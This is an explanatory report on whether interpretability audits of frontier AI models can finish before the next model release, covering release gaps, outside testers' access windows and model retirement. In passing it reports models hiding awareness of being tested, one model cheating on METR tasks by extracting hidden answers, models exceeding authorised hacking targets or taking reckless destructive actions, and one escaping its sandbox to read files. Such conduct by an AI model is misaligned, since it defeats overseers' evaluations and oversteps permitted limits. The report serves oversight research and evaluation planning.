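# Can an interpretability audit finish before the next frontier model is released?

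## What is being compared, and why

An interpretability audit examines one AI model's internal computations for evidence about its safety. Interpretability is the study of those computations, rather than of outputs alone. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. The developer decides when to release and replace a frontier model, so auditors have to work to the developer's schedule.

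Whether an audit can finish in time depends on three durations. The release interval is the number of days between one model release and the next, either from the same developer or from any developer. The access window is how long an outside tester can use a model before its release. The audit length is the time from the first work on the model to a finding that somebody can act on.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a goal of using interpretability when assessing models before release, but warned that such work on new frontier models was at risk of "taking longer than initial release dates". The goal is now listed in the company's *Previous goals* (2026). By October, Anthropic (2026) was reporting, in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, that all its recent system cards, the reports a developer publishes on how it tested a model, contained evidence from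 interpretability. Since a system card normally comes out with the model, some interpretability work evidently does fit before a release. How much fits is harder to say, and depends on what counts as an audit.

### The life of a model on one timeline

The diagram is not to scale.

```
Training            Testers             Model               Successor           Model
ends                get access          released            released            retired
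|-------------------|-------------------|-------------------|-------------------|
                    |---access window---|-release interval--|

|---time for a developer's own audit----|
```

An audit that finishes before a model is released can still change the decision to release it. A later audit can lead the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and may remain useful for longer than the interval between releases. Developers often keep offering a model for months after a successor supersedes it, before retiring it (withdrawing it altogether). But once the successor is released, users start moving to it, and the audit's findings may not apply to the new model.

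The steps in the diagram can happen in a different order. Before training ends, developers can give testers a snapshot (also called a checkpoint), which is a version of the model saved at one point in training. This gives testers extra days, but the model they examine differs slightly from the one the public will get. A developer's own staff may also be using the model before anyone has finished examining it. Under the February goal, the official in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy "can (and usually will)" allow a temporary internal deployment before the audit is complete, provided the audit follows within a reasonable period. For a risk such as sabotage inside the company, the public release date is too late a deadline.

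Testers get different kinds of access, as well as different amounts of time. Black-box access lets a tester see only a model's outputs, while white-box access also shows its internals. An interpretability audit needs white-box access, so three weeks of black-box access don't count as audit time. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outsiders typically get.

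### What a look inside adds to behavioural testing

Behavioural testers give a model prompts and grade its responses. They assume the model behaves in a test roughly as it would in ordinary use. The assumption fails if the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, and testers may be unable to detect this from the outputs alone.

When a language model reads a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Usually no single number stands for the bridge. The standard explanation is superposition, meaning that the model expresses more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons carry a mixture of several. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large stock of parts, called features, while using only a few at a time. Many features match a recognisable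 concept. Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company he heads, in which researchers turned up a feature that matched the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Changing activations while a model runs is called steering. Auditors use it to test whether a feature affects a behaviour, since turning the feature up or down should not change a behaviour it merely accompanies.

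Sparse autoencoders have drawbacks that affect how long an audit takes. Amodei reported over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. If so, the features found would cover about 3% of the model's concepts at best. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes the output of sparse autoencoders as complex objects that trained researchers must interpret carefully.

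Auditors could skip training a new tool for each release if recent findings about single neurons carry over to frontier models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons on safety tasks in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

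Checking whether a model recognises a test can take something simpler still, a probe, which is a single direction in the space of activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The direction is the average difference between the activations that the two prompts produce:

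$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{+}) - a_\ell(x_i^{-})\right)$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ denotes the model's activations at layer $\ell$, one stage of its processing, on the last word fragment of prompt $x$. The real-user prompt is $x_i^{+}$ and the evaluator prompt is $x_i^{-}$. To score a new prompt, the researchers scale $v_\ell$ to length one and measure how far the prompt's activations point along it. A low score means the model's internal state resembles its state when it is told of an evaluator.

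Heidari and colleagues ran this on six open-weight models. In every one, at the best layer, the probe separated ordinary chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models hardly ever mentioned a test. A separate AI model that graded their answers found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe also didn't predict which prompts would draw a remark. The rank correlation between its scores and the grader's stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than a random direction's. But when the researchers steered four of the models along the probe's direction, the grader's average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction has some causal link to what the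 models say.

An AUROC of 0.7 is far from reliable. Real chats also differ from benchmark questions in both style and purpose, and the probe may partly be picking up style. But the gap between what the probe detects and what the model says is wide enough that an auditor should not assume a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, deliberately produced the same gap. They trained coding models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in test-like settings, and then suppressed every detectable mention of testing in the main model's reasoning. A 7.0% difference in type hints between test-like and ordinary settings remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65.3%.

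Those models had a planted habit, but auditors have also found unspoken test awareness in frontier models, where nobody planted it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in plain sentences and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It also reported that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware of the transgression at the time, which a log of the actions alone could not establish.

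The case for examining models' internals may be getting stronger with each generation. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Three depths of audit

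People use the phrase "interpretability audit" for jobs of very different size, and the answer to the timing question changes with the job.

A targeted check addresses one narrow question, such as whether the model internally represents that it is in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has one section on measuring unspoken test awareness and another on inhibiting the model's internal representations of it. This kind of check ends when the question is answered, so its length is fairly easy to plan.

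A broad investigation searches a model's internals for problems that nobody specified in advance. Amodei's essay describes a practice run in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Their job was easier than a real audit because they knew there was a flaw to find. Auditors of a new frontier model don't know that, and their search has no natural end, so they stop when they run out of money or time. Investigator agents, which are AI systems that use a set of tools to audit another model, may let them examine more of the model before then.

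A full account would explain completely how a model produces its behaviour. No one has given one for a frontier model, and two teams that once worked towards one have changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. An audit that requires a full account will not finish before the next release, so only targeted checks and broad investigations are worth timing.

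### Amodei's race, and the case against relying on it

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. A deceptive model would give testers reassuring answers, so he compared questioning it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted a test more like a brain scan, with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, including lying and power-seeking. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability getting there within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. To narrow the gap, he called for more research, rules making companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips, which he believed could give interpretability an extra year or two.

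According to the essay, Anthropic's nearer target was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is now weeks away. In its October 2026 update, the company calls interpretability an important part of its assessments, which is well short of reliably detecting most problems.

Amodei was writing about the maturity of a whole field, which he measures in years, whereas a single audit has days or weeks to finish before a release. A reliable scan that took four months could still come too late for the model in question, and a one-day check could finish on time but be worthless. In a footnote, Amodei says he wants interpretability to work like a hidden exam, so he advises developers not to use its results too often to adjust training within one production run, because each adjustment leaks a little of the exam. Auditing many snapshots during training would ease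 the time pressure, but the final audit would be less useful if developers kept correcting the model in response to earlier results.

A researcher can accept everything Amodei says about behaviour and still doubt that interpretability will deliver high reliability, because evidence from a model's internals has equally serious weaknesses. The tools miss things, as his own figure of 30 million features out of a possible billion suggests. Researchers also lack known cases to test the tools against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that without examples of strategic deception that researchers are reasonably confident are genuine, it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a detector works on it. It is also harder to show that a model has no mechanism for deception than to show that it has one, because an auditor who finds none has to ask how much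 of the model the search covered, and whether even 99% would have been enough. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

On this view, testers should use interpretability alongside other methods, such as having a second AI system read the model's written reasoning, or asking many copies of the model the same question and looking for contradictions. Interpretability can then be worth having even if it is no more accurate than these methods, as long as its errors differ from theirs.

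The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Amodei says in another footnote that interpretability is not the only tool he has in mind, and Anthropic's target covers most problems, not all. The remaining dispute is whether an audit that finds nothing can ever be enough to clear a model for release. So far the evidence favors the doubters. Discoveries like the unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 show that the tools can find problems, but not how many similar ones they missed. An audit that finishes on time and finds nothing is therefore weak grounds for a release unless the auditors can also say what they looked for and how likely they were to find it.

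## Measuring the time between model releases

The measured time between model releases depends on which models are counted. In July 2026 a new AI model came out every few days, with gaps of a week or less, but none set a capability record. Which models to count depends on the purpose of the audit. A team that must examine everything its company ships can count all of that company's releases, while a team that wants to know how long a model will stay at the frontier can count only models that set records.

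### Every release

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of models with their release dates. For July 2026, it lists 12 models from eight companies, released on seven dates. Consecutive dates were one to seven days apart, with a median of four.

Few of the 12 were frontier models. The table includes scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the highest score in July, at 162.5. Two of the July models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored within two points of it. Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 145.2, about the record at the start of April 2025.

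Companies also sell one model in several sizes. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and it had released Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4 12 days after the original. Counting each version as a separate release produces gaps of days, which reflect the size of companies' product ranges more than how fast they replace their frontier models. This count also misses some small releases, because Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* only scores models with at least four benchmark results.

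### New capability records

A stricter count includes only models that scored higher than every earlier model. The current series starts with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

| Record-setter | Developer | Released | Score | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 96 |
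| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 104 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 16 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 28 |
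| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 47 |

The first gap lasted 96 days, with 18 in September, 31 in October, 30 in November and 17 in December. In order of size, the 12 gaps are 16, 23, 28, 42, 47, 49, 55, 56, 58, 61, 96 and 104 days. The median is 52 days, halfway between the middle two values, 49 and 55. Nine gaps were longer than 30 days, but only three were longer than 60.

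Some of these records depend on small, uncertain leads. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the 90% confidence interval for GPT-5 Pro's score is 3.6 points wide. Epoch AI also recalculates all its scores as new results arrive, so a narrow lead can disappear. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September Epoch AI listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. Requiring a lead of at least one point removes o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5. The median of the nine remaining gaps is 56 days, so the doubtful records barely affect the result.

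A more serious flaw for auditors is that the series omits strong models that just miss a record. It leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, because GPT-5.3 Codex came out the same day and scored 1.2 points more. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly a frontier model, and Anthropic audited it before release.

Epoch AI's table stops in mid-August 2026, and several strong models have come out since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September as an upgrade to its June model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, so Fable 5.1 probably held the record for two days.

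Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to endoflife.date, which tracks how long products stay supported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts the two models roughly level at the top of the index.

The new gaps are 84, 2 and 67 days, plus one of 8 days if GPT-6.2 Astra counts as a record. Without Fable 5.1, the first two become a single gap of 86 days. With or without either model, the median gap since September 2024 is between 52 and 55.5 days. The calculation should exclude the gap still open in early December because its final length is unknown.

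### One developer's flagships

An auditor working with one developer usually cares more about when that developer will replace the model under study than about rivals' records. The table below covers the main model lines of the three developers in the record series. Dates beyond the end of Epoch AI's table come from the sources already named.

| Line | Releases | Gaps in days | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
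| Claude Opus | 4 (22 May 2025), 4.1 (5 Aug), 4.5 (24 Nov), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 70 |
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 84, 69 | 76.5 |
| OpenAI GPT | 5 (7 Aug 2025), 5.1 (13 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec), 5.3 Codex (5 Feb 2026), 5.4 (5 Mar), 5.5 (23 Apr), 5.6 Sol (9 Jul), 6 Astra (3 Sep), 6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 56 |
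| Gemini Pro | 2.5 (31 Mar 2025), updates to 2.5 (6 May and 5 Jun), 3 (18 Nov), 3.1 (19 Feb 2026) | 36, 30, 166, 93 | 64.5 |
| Gemini Flash | 3 (17 Dec 2025), 3.5 (19 May 2026), 3.6 (21 Jul), 3.7 (13 Aug) | 153, 63, 23 | 63 |

Most of these rows depend on a judgement about which models count as flagships. OpenAI's row is clearest at the recent end, where *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the frontier model and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. GPT-5.3 Codex, which appears earlier in the row, shares its name with OpenAI's coding tool, so an auditor might reasonably treat it as a specialised model. Without it, the gap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is 84 days, and OpenAI's median gap rises from 56 to 75 days.

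Opus was Anthropic's top model line until Fable 5 arrived, 12 days after Opus 4.8. A customer who always wants the strongest Claude model would count a gap of 12 days, while a company that had built its product on Opus would have waited 57 days for Opus 5.

After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, the next Google model to score higher in Epoch AI's table was Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, 175 days later. An auditor waiting for the next Pro model would have missed this release. Google has since moved to Gemini 4, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, reported on 18 November that the new Gemini 4 Neon was slightly more intelligent than Gemini 4 Carbon.

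Release dates need some care because the date in a model's name can differ from its listed release date. Anthropic puts a date in many of its models' technical names, and for Opus 4.5 that date is 1 November 2025, 23 days before the release. Epoch AI gives 25 January 2024 as the release date of a model it labels "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)".

Some releases also happen in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a rollout first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users "over the coming days". Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to vetted partners, so the general public never gets them. Errors of a few days hardly change a median of 50 or 70 days, but they matter to an auditor working to a specific deadline.

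### Shrinking, or just irregular?

The first six record gaps average 65 days and the last six average 41, but the difference could be due to chance. A rank correlation gives a rough test of whether there is a trend. It would be −1 if every gap were shorter than the one before, 1 if every gap were longer, and about 0 if there were no trend. For the 12 gaps up to June 2026 it is −0.45. A random order would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. Including the releases since June weakens the trend further, to between −0.13 and −0.38 depending on which of the doubtful records count.

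The gaps between records have also been irregular over a longer period. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days from March 2023. The next three records lasted 40, 34 and 38 days, in the spring of 2024, and the one after that lasted 84 days, until o1-mini. So gaps of about five weeks are not new. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Capability has grown more steadily than the dates suggest, and developers have released the gains in uneven steps.

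The evidence that individual developers are releasing models faster is mixed. Opus releases have sped up: the first three gaps average 86 days and the last three average 53. The rank correlation between release order and gap length is −0.82, which a random order would match or exceed about one time in 30. This is decent evidence of a trend, but it is weaker because Opus was one of five lines searched for one. OpenAI's gaps show no trend (rank correlation 0.1), and its last four were longer on average than its first four. Artificial Analysis wrote that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence", and the Flash gaps of 153, 63 and 23 days are consistent with that, but there are only three of them.

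Anthropic's releases across all its model lines have clearly become more frequent. The site endoflife.date lists Claude releases on six dates in 2025 and on 12 in 2026 up to 9 November. The average gap between those dates fell from 55 days to 25. In the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic also released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. An auditor who follows one model line still has about two months between releases, but a team that audits every line has less than half as much time per release date as in 2025.

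A cautious plan would use the short end of the relevant row, which is 28 days for OpenAI's flagships and 42 days for Opus. Relying on the median would be a mistake because half of all gaps are shorter, and several recent ones lasted four weeks or less. It would also be a mistake to assume that gaps will keep shrinking.

### How long a model lasts after its successor arrives

A model usually stays on sale for most of a year after it is superseded. The retirement dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and, for Opus 4.5, from endoflife.date.

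| Model | Successor released | Retirement date | Days on offer | Of these, after successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 22 May 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 360 | 273 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 Aug 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 | 314 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24 Nov 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 Feb 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 286 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 Feb 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 424 | 351 |

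Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its release, on 5 August 2026, which was the "not sooner than" date in an older copy of its deprecation page. Opus 4 outlasted its date on that page by 32 days and Sonnet 4.5 by 62 days, and Opus 4.5 is due to outlast its own by 59 days. The "not sooner than" date is therefore safe to plan around. For Fable 5.2, it would be 9 November 2027 if the date on endoflife.date follows the same one-year practice.

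Anthropic also gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. It retires models because keeping them available is costly and complex, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Claude Opus 3 lasted 672 days, so recent Claude models have been retired sooner than some of their predecessors.

These dates apply to the platforms that Anthropic runs. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own schedules, so a model can remain available there after Anthropic retires it. An open-weight model has no comparable end date, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it.

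Some auditing could also continue after a model is retired. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retirement, but it has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that define the model), so its own staff could still examine a retired model's internals. Outside auditors would need Anthropic's permission, as they would for white-box access to a Claude model that is still available.

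### Does supersession make an audit worthless?

The strongest reason to treat the next model's release as an audit's deadline is that findings after that point are too late to inform the release of either the audited model or its successor. If the audit was meant to inform a release decision, it no longer can, because both models are already out and the developer has no reason to hold back the one it has replaced.

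An audit's finding may also be wrong about the new model. OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, without the extra protections it normally adds to its own products. Claude Fable 5 scored 18.3%, where lower is better, and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released 84 days later and numbered as a minor upgrade, scored 9.5%. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score fell from 22.0% to 2.4%. In another OpenAI test, which set difficult or impossible hacking tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. An auditor who had spent the summer tracing the cause of that behaviour in Sol would have explained something that Astra no longer did, at least in that test.

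Developers also change the safeguards around a model when they release a new version. Axios reported that Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's safeguards to intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. If an auditor had found worrying biological knowledge in Fable 5 and judged it acceptable because of its safeguards, they would need to revisit that judgement for Fable 5.1 even if the knowledge hadn't changed.

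An audit that finishes after the next release can still be useful, because the developer can act on its findings while customers are using the old model. Opus 4 remained available for 314 days after Opus 4.1 replaced it, more than four times as long as it had been the newest Opus. Some customers keep using an old model until the developer retires it, because switching means testing their software again. A serious flaw in the old model can still harm those customers and the people they serve.

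The old and new models may also have a lot in common. Developers seldom publish enough about training for an outsider to know how much two versions share, and the time between releases is a poor guide. Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored 5.0 points higher on Epoch AI's index, while Opus 4.7 came 70 days after Opus 4.6 and scored only 0.9 points higher. The scores aren't conclusive either, since a model can change its behaviour without becoming more capable, as the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 suggests. An auditor who wants to carry a finding over has to ask the developer what the two models share, or repeat part of the work on the new one.

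Repeating an investigation often takes much less work than doing it the first time. Suppose a broad investigation of the old model took weeks and found that it recognised certain tests without saying so. The auditor now knows what to look for and can run a targeted check on the successor. A probe built from a few pairs of prompts is quick to rebuild, but a sparse autoencoder may need retraining if the new model's activations differ much. The old results also serve as a baseline. If the signs of test awareness have disappeared, the developer can ask which part of the training removed them, and whether the model has stopped recognising tests or has only stopped showing it in the way the auditor measured. The same question applies to Astra's perfect record on the hacking tasks.

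On balance, when a new model replaces an audited one, an audit that found nothing loses much more of its value than one that found a problem. A problem in the old model is a reason to look for the same thing in the new one, and it remains a danger to anyone still using the old one. A clean result can't be assumed to hold for the new model, because new training can introduce problems the old one didn't have. A developer that wants to cite an audit as grounds for releasing a model therefore needs an audit of that model, finished before its release date. An audit meant to protect existing users has to finish before the model is retired, and an earlier finding protects them for longer.

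## How long outside testers get before a release

The developer sets both the start date and the deadline for outside testers. For the models with published figures, testers have mostly had between a few days and three weeks. As far as the published accounts show, they could use the models but not examine their activations, so they could not have spent any of that time on an interpretability audit.

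### Published windows

Developers and testers publish these figures in system cards and test reports, usually in passing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects many of them. An AI model drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so anyone relying on a figure should confirm it in the original document.

Testers with seven days of access can rarely work for all seven. They may lose some days to technical setup, and their results may be due before the last day. The table below lists access time and working time separately.

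METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, did much of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models. A dash marks a figure missing from the sources used here.

| Model | Released | Tester | Access | Work |
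|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | From 15 days before release | 12 days |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | From 9 days before release | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | – | Mostly within one week |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | From 28 days before release | Three weeks |
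| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | UK institute | From 7 days before release | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | From 4 Nov | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | UK institute | By 11 days before release | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of attack testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | – |
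| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | CAISI | One week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | From 12 days before release | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – |

Half of the 14 testing windows with a known length lasted a week or less. Only the tests of o3 and GPT-5 ran for as long as three weeks. The o3 row has two figures because OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

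METR's evaluation of GPT-5 has the most detailed timeline. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. The evaluation took three weeks. The four weeks of possible access contained 20 working days, but it is unclear whether METR could still use the model during the last few.

Testing windows have not grown steadily. METR's time with Anthropic's models grew from about a week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 10 business days for Mythos 5.1, but the UK institute's fell from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave METR seven days for GPT-4.5, and METR then spent three weeks on GPT-5 but only two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

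These figures may not be typical, since many developers have not disclosed how long their outside tests lasted. One developer covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reported that its longest continuous outside access lasted more than two weeks and at most three, which matches the top of the table.

Outside testers may have had longer with older models. People testing GPT-4o for OpenAI had access to various snapshots from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the release on 13 May. But miclchen inferred the ten-week figure from the overall dates, and individual testers may have had much less time. Google gave outside groups black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

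### Releases since May 2026

METR described its access to Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers that model and Fable 5.1, a version with the same weights but stricter safeguards. Over 10 business days, METR sent prompts to Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's servers and could read its written reasoning. METR had time to run three tests: an open-ended research task, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and a set of conceptual arguments.

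METR relied more on what Anthropic told it than on these tests. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and called its assessment preliminary. With a lot of help from Anthropic, METR was able to give a tentative answer to one question about capability in two weeks.

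METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not when OpenAI provided it. METR used the final version and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. Its report is dated 26 June, 13 days before OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

Outsiders have tested other recent models too. According to Anthropic, the UK institute tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. METR also contributed a report on Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews. Outside testing has therefore continued, but the 10 business days for Mythos 5.1 are only one data point for how long it now lasts.

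### What testers could not do in the time

The clearest case of a short window limiting outside testing is Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It judged that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. The model was released 12 days after Apollo first got access, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing.

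Anthropic released the model on 5 February anyway. An outside test that ends this way isn't evidence for or against the model. A reader who sees only that Apollo "had access" could easily mistake that for an endorsement.

Testers who get three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026). They can run existing tests and find obvious problems. This seriously limits the search for deception, because when a model behaves unexpectedly in a standard test, testers may need to design a new one to find out why.

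Cheating complicated METR's attempt to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task (measured by how long people take) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It doesn't attribute this to a lack of time, but fixing the affected tasks and running them again would have taken more time.

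METR spent its seven days testing an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5, and an early snapshot can be much weaker than the released model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026. Reassuring results from the early snapshot would have been weak evidence that the partners' version was safe.

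The safeguards around a model can also change late. The UK institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Starting the test earlier would help with this only if the developer also finished its changes earlier.

Short tests can still find problems. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it. A longer window mainly helps testers find less obvious problems, and it gives more reason to trust a clean result.

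### The norm of 20 business days

Two documents recommend giving outside testers 20 business days, or four calendar weeks without holidays. Each qualifies this figure in ways that a developer in a hurry could use to justify a shorter period.

The first is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which applies to developers that sign it. Appendix 3.4 describes a period of 20 business days or more as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". These risks include loss of control over an AI system. Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe the figure as a requirement, but the word "most" allows exceptions. A signatory could argue for less time for a quick automated test, and an auditor could equally argue for more time for a difficult investigation.

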